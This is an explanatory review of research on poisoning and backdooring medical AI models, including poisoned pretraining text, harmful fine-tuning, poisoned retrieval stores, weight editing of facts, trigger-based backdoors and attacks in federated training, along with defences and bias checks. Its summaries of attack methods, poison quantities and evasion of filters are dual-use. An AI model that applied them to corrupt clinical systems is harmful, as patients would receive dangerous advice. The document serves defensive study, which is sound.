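For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University replaced part of The Pile with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the false articles, which cost less than $100 for 50,000.

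The first poisoned models were small for language models, at 1.3 billion parameters, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of their training text. According to TechSpot, they produced more harmful content both on the attacked topics and on medical topics the researchers had not attacked. In subpopulation attacks, these effects are called target damage and collateral damage.

The researchers then lowered the share of false text in the training data, using models with 4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest share with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, or one million tokens. That took 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate.

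Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers as writing that this "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". That could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or of 4.8% relative to the unpoisoned model's rate. Neither Tangermann nor Artsi and colleagues, who repeat the figure, give that rate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information. If both figures describe the same model, the unpoisoned rate would be roughly 2% to 3% on the first reading. On the second, it would be just under 7%, and the rise would be only about a third of a percentage point.

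Percentage points are the much more likely meaning. The researchers reviewed hundreds of passages by hand, according to the supplement to their article. With 500 passages per model, chance alone would often move the rate by more than a point, so they could hardly have found a rise of a third of a point significant.

The poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones on standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are mostly exam questions from across medicine, so falsehoods about vaccines would affect few of the answers. Models this small may also do little better than guessing on the harder exams, in which case their scores could not fall much.

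Alber and colleagues tried three repairs. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and fine-tuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. But these models had been trained only to continue text. They lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions or use documents, and the researchers accept that the repairs might work better on a finished product.

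### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The same team also built a filter that checks a model's finished answers. The filter relies on a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that each have three parts, such as "aspirin / may treat / fever". Another language model, GPT-4, first rewrites the answer as statements in this form. A smaller program then looks for the closest match among the graph's 416,302 statements, and the filter treats any statement it cannot find as false. A separate step handles negatives, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph does not contain the claim that aspirin treats it.

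The filter flagged 91.9% of harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, but both sources report a combined score (F1) of 85.7%, which is consistent only with 80.3%.

The filter would raise many more false alarms in a hospital than its precision suggests. It classified 78.1% of the test passages correctly. Together with the other figures, this implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model wrote 1,000 passages and 70 were harmful, close to the rate at the lowest dose, the filter would catch 64 of them but also flag roughly 525 harmless ones. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, so doctors would soon learn to ignore the filter.

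Three-part statements also leave out who the patient is. "Aspirin / may treat / fever" is true for adults, but doctors avoid aspirin in feverish children because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction. An answer recommending aspirin for a child's fever could therefore pass the check.

### Does the number of false documents matter, or their share?

If an attack's success depends on the share of false text, larger training sets are harder to attack. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate applies the 0.001% share to a larger corpus. If success depends instead on the number of false documents, the original 2,000 might be enough.

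The main evidence that poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

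The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than 20-fold drop in share with no clear loss of effect. The result also held for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and for fine-tuning a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In the fine-tuning tests, the number of poisoned examples remained the most important factor as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

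This is strong evidence about simple backdoors in language models, but applying the figure of 250 to medical images, or to harm against a patient group, is an extrapolation. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so clean documents do not contradict what the model learns about it. However, the corpus contains many true statements about vaccines, which can contradict a false claim about one. The 60 topics in the New York study appear more than 14 million times in The Pile. The effect of an ordinary medical falsehood may therefore depend heavily on its share of the text on that topic.

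The image studies also show no fixed number of false records that works for every attack. Neither the 2020 face attack nor the pneumonia attack used a trigger, but the face attack needed only a few dozen false records, while the pneumonia attack had to flip more than half of the youngest group's positive labels to do serious harm.

Later training may also remove a backdoor. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching tests, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

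*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. When poisoned text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the corpus, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share of the corpus, so the result cannot separate the effects of number and share. Most work on this question still uses simple behaviours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, studied gibberish and language switching.

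Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user, always with the same first name, asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete 19th-century one. When that user later asked about other things, the model replied in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. The rate rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received ordinary bird names.

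The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the odd style goes with birds or with the user. The clean examples show that it goes with the user, because they have the same task without the user or the style. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100 instead of 600, a second model used the style only 7.7% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. They put a mark on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and labelled them all as sevens. A model trained on these pictures alone misread 9.8% of marked test digits other than sevens as sevens. The figure rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits to the training data. Handwritten digits are very different from X-rays, but the result suggests that a hospital could miss a backdoor if it tests a supplier's batch by training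 a model on that batch alone. The backdoor could still appear once the hospital mixes the batch with clean records.

### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct medical test of fine-tuning in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, and their attack needed no trigger. They used 1,200 discharge notes from a public hospital database, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each patient, they generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three requests: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, ordered unnecessary scans and prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

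They then fine-tuned copies of several models on the normal answers and other copies on the harmful ones. The first figure in each cell is the rate after training on normal answers, and the second is the rate after training on harmful ones:

| Model | Recommended the vaccine | Recommended the dangerous drug pair | Ordered an ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
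| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

PMC-Llama's extra training on medical text did not protect it. Newer models were no safer, and Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the earlier Llama-2 models. The altered models behaved similarly on a second set of patients, taken from published case reports.

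These results are for heavy poisoning. The harm grew as the researchers raised the share of harmful examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. The number of harmful examples rose with the share, so the experiment does not show which mattered. It suggests that changing a model's everyday medical advice takes much heavier poisoning than planting a backdoor. A vendor or contractor that writes the whole fine-tuning set could poison a model this heavily, and so could someone who fine-tunes a public model and offers it for download.

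The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores on three medical benchmarks after normal and harmful training, and they describe the effect on general medical ability as negligible. Most differences were small, but one score fell from 67.7% to 61.2% and another from 73.6% to 69.9%, more than chance would easily explain. A buyer could notice drops of this size by comparing the model with a normally trained version, but a score of 70% would not look suspicious to a buyer who had only the poisoned one. In the more general tests of *PoisonForge* (2026), where 1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, benchmark scores moved by an average of only one percentage point.

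Yang, Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell the harmful answers from the normal ones, and it was right less than 1% of the time. The poisoned models tended to have larger changes in their weights, but a hospital would need a clean version of the same model for comparison. Rewording each request before it reached the model lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average. If the attacker had also trained the model on reworded requests, the drop was only about 10 points.

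### Poisoned reference documents

Developers often add a retrieval store so that a model can answer more accurately by drawing on real medical documents. This works only if the documents are sound. Some medical systems search by image. Given a new X-ray, they find the most similar one in the store and pass it, along with its report, to a model that handles both images and text.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added 40 false entries to reference stores of medical images and reports, less than 1% of the total. They altered each entry's image almost invisibly, so that the search would rank it close to many ordinary scans, and reworded its report in ways a doctor might find plausible. A reworded report might describe a severe finding as moderate, or recommend a check-up in six months instead of an immediate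 scan. Obvious errors work less well, because the model may correct them using medical information from its training.

The attacker in these tests did not know what doctors would ask and had no access to the model's internals, but had a sample of images like those in the store. An earlier study, *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025), tested a much higher poisoning rate, 15%.

The researchers tested five models on five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The tasks were answering yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, writing reports and classifying images. In their scoring for questions and classification, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect. Here are the scores before and after poisoning for three of the collections, averaged over different search programs:

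| Model | Yes-or-no questions, IU-XRay chest X-rays | Yes-or-no questions, MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | Classifying bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.6 → 79.2 | 37.8 → 33.8 | 93.3 → 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 93.9 → 92.8 | 73.2 → 65.1 | 92.0 → 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.6 → 68.0 | 40.6 → 31.7 | 90.5 → 76.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 53.2 → 42.7 | 41.3 → 26.6 | 76.4 → 66.2 |
| LLaVA-Med | 72.5 → 55.9 | 65.9 → 53.4 | 69.4 → 59.8 |

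GPT-4o's score, which is adjusted for guessing, fell from 89.6 to 79.2. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, that means ordinary accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. The reported average loss across all tests was 8.78%. A few scores rose, all where the model was already close to guessing.

The averages include many questions for which the search never returned a false entry. When it did return one, GPT-4o scored only 61.5 on the first set of X-rays and no better than guessing on the bowel tissue. A hospital could easily miss this because even the poisoned store appeared to improve the overall score on those X-rays, which was 67.4 without any retrieval store.

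Simple filters for unusual images, unusual text, and entries whose image and report did not match barely changed how often the search returned the false entries. Checking who added each document, and when, may therefore be more useful than checking whether it looks strange.

### How false text could reach one patient group

The simplest way to harm one patient group is to spread falsehoods about a disease or drug that mainly concerns it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* uses breast cancer, which affects far more women than men, as its case study. If an attack's success depends on the share of false text within a topic, rare diseases could be easier targets than common ones because there are fewer true documents to outweigh the false ones. None of the poisoning studies described here tested this.

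A false statement can also name the patient group it targets, for instance by claiming that a drug is safe in pregnancy. Unlike an X-ray model, a language model often does not have to infer the patient's group, because medical notes usually give age, sex and diagnoses.

Advice that is the same for everyone can still do most of its harm to one group. In their fine-tuning study, Yang, Jin and colleagues found harmful answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys, and an MRI scanner can interfere with a pacemaker. The study's overall rates count these cases the same as a needless scan that harmed nobody.

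None of these poisoning studies measured harm by patient group. Alber and colleagues compared medical topics, and the two more recent medical studies compared tasks, models and datasets. It is therefore unknown whether false text can harm one group while sparing the rest, as false labels can. The spillover to other topics in the New York study suggests that false text may be less selective than false labels.

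Artsi and colleagues describe a study that gave nine unpoisoned models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different social and demographic profiles. The models' recommendations varied with the profile even though the clinical details were identical. Researchers could run the same cases through a clean model and a poisoned copy to measure how much of the difference between groups came from the poison.

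## Altered models: edited weights, backdoors and shared training

An attacker can also change a clinical model without touching the hospital's data. Anyone with write access to the model's weights can edit them directly, a supplier can train hidden behaviour into a model before delivery, and a partner in a joint training project can send harmful updates. The evidence again comes from laboratory studies, and much of it concerns general-purpose models rather than medical ones.

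### Editing one stored fact

It is possible to change a single fact in a language model by adjusting one layer. When the model reads "insulin treats", the layer turns the words into a list of numbers, the key k, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. The result, Wk, is another list of numbers, which steers the model towards "high blood sugar". An attacker can adjust W so that the same key gives a false value, v*, which steers the model towards "low blood sugar" instead. For any key q, the layer's output then becomes:

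new output = Wq + s × (v* − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

C describes how keys usually vary, and s measures how closely q resembles k. For the insulin key, s is 1, so the false value replaces the true one. A reworded question about insulin produces a similar key, so most of the change still applies. For an unrelated topic, s is close to 0 and the output hardly changes.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used this method on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, changing about 1.1% of the weights. They tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After the edits, the models were less likely to complete a sentence correctly and much more likely to give the false ending, even when the researchers reworded the prompt.

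They also wrote false statements to match questions from the US medical licensing exam and planted them in Llama-3. The altered model gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time. This figure only approximates the attack's success rate, because it counts every changed answer, including any that the original model got wrong.

The edits did not change the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. But this is a weak test, because an error about insulin barely affects how well a model predicts other sentences. Judging by the 36.0% figure, an exam that covered the edited facts would have revealed the damage.

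*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a breast cancer case study, tested attacks on BioGPT, an older model trained on biomedical text. One edit replaced Tylenol as the treatment for pain with mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. The researchers tested the model on 1,936 question-and-answer pairs and compared editing with fine-tuning on false answers.

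The paper describes both attacks as successful, but it credits only fine-tuning with making the planted words much more frequent than in a clean model's answers. The edited models' text was less coherent and further from the correct answers, so ordinary quality checks could have raised suspicion. The paper's conclusion that standard measures hardly distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones therefore fits the fine-tuned models better than the edited ones.

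Later work suggests that edits are shallower than Han and colleagues believed. They thought the false facts had become part of the model's internal knowledge, but *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that edited models could return to their original answer when the prompt included certain extra context. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits often exploit shortcuts in the network instead of giving the model a real understanding of the new fact. A planted falsehood may therefore appear in one conversation and not in the next, which makes the attack less reliable but also makes an error harder to reproduce when a doctor reports it.

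Researchers have also had some success in finding and undoing edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the planted answer from the altered weights alone with up to 99% accuracy, and reversed up to 94% of edits. But a defender may not know which editing method the attacker used, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one method work poorly on others. It also reports that changes to the weights are hard to reverse without the original model. A hospital that has kept a trusted copy of the original can restore it.

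An edit, like false text, can harm one patient group if the altered fact concerns that group. Han and colleagues give the example of a false claim that aspirin is safe for all children. Neither medical study measured harm by patient group.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests the wrong one. The attacker adds a short phrase to some of the training examples and changes their answers to agree with the user. The finished model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but it accepts almost any wrong suggestion when the phrase is present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have to guess it to expose the backdoor.

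The pneumonia attack by Kulkarni and colleagues had no trigger, so measuring the targeted group's error rate on clean labels would expose it. A backdoored X-ray model would pass the same check, because none of the test images would contain the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker usually has to get the trigger into a patient's image or notes. This requires continuing access but lets the attacker target individual patients.

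In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in four language models that predict from clinical notes whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They added a trigger to some of the notes, changed those patients' recorded outcomes and trained part of each model to concentrate on the trigger. They trained the models on 14,068 hospital visits and tested them on another 3,107.

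| Model | AUC of clean model | AUC of backdoored model, no trigger | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

A hospital that tested these models only on ordinary notes would have had no reason to reject them. In another test on ClinicalBERT, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time whether it changed "death" to "alive" or "alive" to "death".

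The change from "alive" to "death" is stronger evidence that the trigger works. Without the trigger, that model was right for 89.1% of visits. Even if all its errors were false predictions of death, they would affect only about 12% of survivors, so the trigger must explain most of the 90.3%. The change from "death" to "alive" is harder to judge. Even without the trigger, a model might predict "alive" for many of the patients who died, because about 88% of all patients survived.

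Lyu and colleagues controlled the training process as well as the data, so their results apply best to a dishonest developer and less well to a clerk who can only add text to notes.

### Backdoors that implant bias

A backdoor can also bias what a model writes about a subject. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker built the model and could poison any share of the fine-tuning data, from 5% to 100%. They tried to make the 2023 model Llama-2 more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Particular words triggered some attacks, while the topic itself triggered others, however the user phrased the question.

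Another language model rated the answers from 0, meaning no negativity, to 1, meaning extreme negativity. The attacks hardly made the model more positive, possibly because its answers were already favourable. They were much better at making it negative. The table shows average results for the strongest attack, which used the topic as its trigger, and for the two defences the researchers tried:

| Version of the model | Negativity | General knowledge test |
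|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 46% |
| After the attack | 0.37 | 46% |
| After the attack and CROW | 0.39 | 40% |
| After the attack and CleanGen | 0.14 | 46% |

CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It did not remove the bias introduced by the strongest attack. It worked better against the other attacks, but scores on the general knowledge test fell to between 29% and 40%. A hospital that used CROW could end up with a safer model that performed noticeably worse.

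CleanGen compares the model's word choices with those of a second, trusted model and replaces suspicious words. It brought negativity close to the original level under every attack without lowering test scores, though it needs about twice the computing power. The trusted model in these tests was the same Llama-2 from before the attack, which is an unusual advantage. A hospital with an untouched copy of its model could often use that copy instead. The results are less informative for a hospital whose only trusted model is a different one.

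### When a patient's own features are the trigger

Some backdoors are triggered by the user's own language or voice, so nobody has to add anything to the input. The trigger in *BadLingual* (2025) is the language the user writes in, so the backdoor affects only speakers of that language. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) used a person's voice as the trigger in an attack on Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The model wrote the attacker's text for 90.2% of recordings of the main target, an actor. For four other actors, the average rates were between 49.9% and 67.7%. Other people's voices almost never triggered the backdoor. Hospitals use speech recognition to write notes, so a similar attack might target one doctor or patient.

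A patient's age, sex or race can trigger a backdoor only if the model can recognise it in the input, as it often can in notes and X-rays. A backdoor with such a common trigger is hard to hide, because any test set that includes the group also includes the trigger, so the group's error rate would rise in ordinary testing. During training, unpoisoned records from the group would also contradict the false rule the attacker wants the model to learn, which seldom happens when the trigger is a rare phrase.

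A backdoor triggered by sex alone is much the same as a subpopulation attack. A backdoor would be harder to find if its trigger were rare in the test data, such as a language spoken by only a few of the hospital's patients.

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) avoided this problem by making the backdoor depend on both a group and an added trigger. The attack targeted models that detect abusive comments. In the poisoned data, comments about the target group had false labels when the trigger was present, while comments about other groups kept their correct labels, so the model learned to respond to the trigger only for the target group. On average, the attack worked on more than 85% of triggered comments about that group, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

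Without the trigger, the models treated the groups fairly. A hospital that compared error rates by patient group would therefore miss a similar backdoor.

Some people may also set off a trigger by accident because they naturally resemble it. *FIDA* (2026), a study of attacks on face-analysis models, warned of this but did not measure how often it happens. It also found that attack success differed among five race groups.

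### One base model, many hospitals

Developers often build medical software on a base model that someone else trained. If that model has a backdoor, every product built on it may inherit it. Comparing two vendors' products may not reveal the backdoor if both started from the same model.

The PoisonGPT demonstration showed how an altered model could spread. Researchers edited a public language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

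Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), after fine-tuning on clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and every time on another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), training on an unrelated task cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base model, so a buyer would not have noticed the backdoor from the accuracy.

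The amount of poisoned data seems to affect whether a backdoor survives later training. The models in *Malice in Agentland* were trained on data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. In the earlier study of agents, which used far less poisoned data, the trigger rarely worked after later training. A malicious supplier can poison a large share of the data, but an outsider who plants web pages usually cannot.

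An attacker may not need to alter the base model. Developers can adapt a medical image model without changing its weights by training a "prompt", a short list of numbers that the model takes as input alongside the names of the diseases. These prompts are easy to share. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored prompts that respond to an almost invisible pattern in an image. They moved these prompts between four medical models and tested them on six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images.

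Some backdoors worked on models they were not made for, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. A hospital that replaced its base model but kept the old prompt could therefore keep the backdoor. Khan and colleagues also used a small set of clean images to train a replacement prompt to differ from the suspect prompt. This weakened the attacks more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did.

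### Unsafe files and what a signature proves

Just opening a model file can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to share models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add other commands to them. If an employee opens such a file without safeguards, the commands run with that employee's permissions, which may allow the attacker to steal patient records.

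The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a safetensors file does not run code from it. But the format does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers. Some models also come with separate program files, which need to be checked separately. It is safer to open an unfamiliar model first on an isolated computer that holds no patient data.

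Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes to find out whether someone has changed a model file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight gives a different code. A hospital that gets a model from a third party can compare the file's hash with the original publisher's, but it needs to get the correct hash from a source the attacker cannot alter.

A digital signature also ties the file to its publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the hash, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it, but not that the model was sound when it was signed.

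A vendor's signature on a model file can be valid even if an engineer edited the weights before the vendor signed it, or if the vendor unknowingly built the model on a backdoored base. A thief with the secret key could also sign altered models. Han and colleagues therefore also propose a permanent record of every update and automatic medical tests before anyone accepts a new version, although nobody has tested them widely in practice. These measures would help only if hospitals learned of each change, which depends partly on their contracts.

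### Training a model together

In federated learning, each hospital's update lists how much to change each weight. The coordinator usually takes an average in which larger hospitals count for more:

new weight = old weight + Σ pᵢΔᵢ, where pᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ

Here Δᵢ is the update from hospital i, mᵢ is the number of records it used, and pᵢ is its share of all the records.

A dishonest partner in shared training can train normally on false records or tamper directly with the training and the update. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, note that label flipping can target one subpopulation here too. They recommend limiting how much any partner can contribute, examining each partner's updates and looking for outliers.

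Suppose five hospitals of equal size send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one weight, and the 10 is malicious. The mean is 2.8, almost three times the honest hospitals' average, and a larger false number would raise it further. The median, or middle value, is 1.0 however large the false number is.

If the fifth update is instead an honest 3.0 from a hospital with unusual patients, the mean is 1.4, but the median is still 1.0, the same as if that hospital had not taken part. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives about 1.03 in both cases. These methods, called robust averaging, ignore a distant update whether it is malicious or honest.

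The harm could be greatest when one hospital treats patients the others rarely see. If only one of the five treats children, the other four may send near-zero updates for a weight that matters mainly for children. The median would then also be close to zero, so the shared model would learn little from the children's records.

### Does robust averaging harm minority sites?

Many robust methods assume that honest sites hold similar data, as *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out. Hospitals often do not. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight ways of combining updates on three public medical datasets, divided by the hospital or region that supplied the records. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants who may send anything at all.)

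| Dataset | Sites | Largest site's share of training data | Sites that robust methods tended to discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 | 40.9% | The smallest, with 6.2% |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 | 28.6% | Larger ones |
| Skin lesions | 6 | 53.4% | Larger ones |

When every site had an equal vote, the median and similar methods gave less influence to whichever site sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, but in the other two datasets larger sites tended to lose influence. Robust averaging therefore reduces a hospital's influence according to how far its updates differ from the others, and size is only a rough guide to that difference.

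These results measure a hospital's influence on the shared model, not the model's accuracy for that hospital's patients. They also describe hospitals rather than patient groups, and members of a minority may attend every hospital in the project. There is still little direct evidence of harm to minority patients. Malkani cites one earlier experiment that found unfairness between demographic groups under robust averaging, but it used general tabular data.

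Giving larger hospitals more weight can also let one of them determine the result. In the skin data, one centre had more than half the images, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's update, whatever the other five submitted. When that centre was the attacker, the attack reduced the accuracy of methods that relied on these weights by between 16.1 and 25.1 percentage points.

With equal votes, the attack itself caused a drop of only 2.3 to 3.8 points. Losing the centre's honest data, which neither voting rule can restore, caused a further drop of 7.5 to 10.4 points. Malkani separated the two effects by retraining the model without that centre.

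Some methods also need more participants than a small project has. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, or five hospitals for a single attacker. Bulyan, a stricter method, needs at least 4f + 3, or seven hospitals for a single attacker.

Newer methods are designed to better handle differences between hospitals. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two existing methods can give biased results when there are outliers, and proposes a new one that limits how much a distant update counts. But distance alone is not enough to tell whether an update comes from an attacker or from a hospital with unusual patients.

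An attack on one patient group does not have to produce an outlier either. If a partner flips labels only for young patients with pneumonia, most of its update may look normal. Malkani measured overall accuracy and sometimes the worst result at any honest site, so the experiments do not show whether robust averaging would stop such an attack.

A coordinator could instead test each update on trusted records before accepting it, and check the error rate for every patient group. Some existing methods use a clean dataset this way. The dataset would have to include enough of the unusual patients, because otherwise the coordinator might reject the legitimate update of 3.0 along with the malicious update of 10.

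## Telling an attack from ordinary bias

Clinical models often do worse for some patient groups even when no one has attacked them, and an attacker who adds false labels to the training data can produce much the same pattern. Measuring errors by group can therefore reveal harm, but finding the cause takes further checks.

### Gaps that nobody planted

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured underdiagnosis in models trained on three large public X-ray collections and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. Underdiagnosis is the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three with race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often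 even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

The same patients received fewer false diagnoses of disease. Random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models were biased towards calling these groups healthy. Part of the cause may be the labels, which programs had extracted from radiologists' reports. If doctors already underdiagnose a group, their reports contain that mistake and the model learns it. The pattern differed in the National Institutes of Health collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, although the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

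Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that handles both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used American program selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Abtahi and colleagues note that a race-adjusted formula for kidney function also delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022.

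*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the gaps to the decision threshold. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model had a significant race difference in AUC, but the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

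The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. This happens when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores overall. Randomly flipped labels have the same effect, so normal AUCs with unequal error rates could come from either ordinary bias or poisoning.

### Five checks

| Check | Likely result after poisoning | Likely result with ordinary bias |
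|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group, on labels the supplier never handled | One group does much worse than in the supplier's own test | The gap also appears in the supplier's test, unless the supplier's labels are biased |
| Re-reading a sample of labels | False labels cluster in one group and mostly point the same way | Labels are mostly correct, or the errors follow a labelling program or a difficult diagnosis |
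| Provenance records | Unexplained changes come from one account, batch or site | Nothing unusual |
| Comparison with earlier versions | Errors rise suddenly after an update | The gap is old, or began with a known change such as a new scanner |
| Comparison across vendors | Only one vendor's model has the gap | Several vendors' models have it |

No single result can distinguish an attack from ordinary bias. A faulty labelling program can also produce false labels that cluster in one group, and if an attacker was active from the start, there is no clean earlier version for comparison.

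The first check depends on which patients are tested. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for tests on representative consecutive patients, which stops a tester from picking easy cases. Comparing patients within one hospital also helps. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from several hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, although none did within either hospital. Differences in AUC between insurance groups disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age at the same hospital.

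If radiologists tend to miss a disease in one group, a new panel of radiologists relabeling the data may miss it too. A later scan, a laboratory result or the patient's eventual diagnosis is a more independent check. The hospital also needs each patient's age, sex and other group details, which can conflict with a policy of keeping less data.

### How many patients a check needs

Suppose a hospital expects a false negative rate (FNR) of 20% in a group and observes 40%. A simple 95% interval for the true rate is:

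p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

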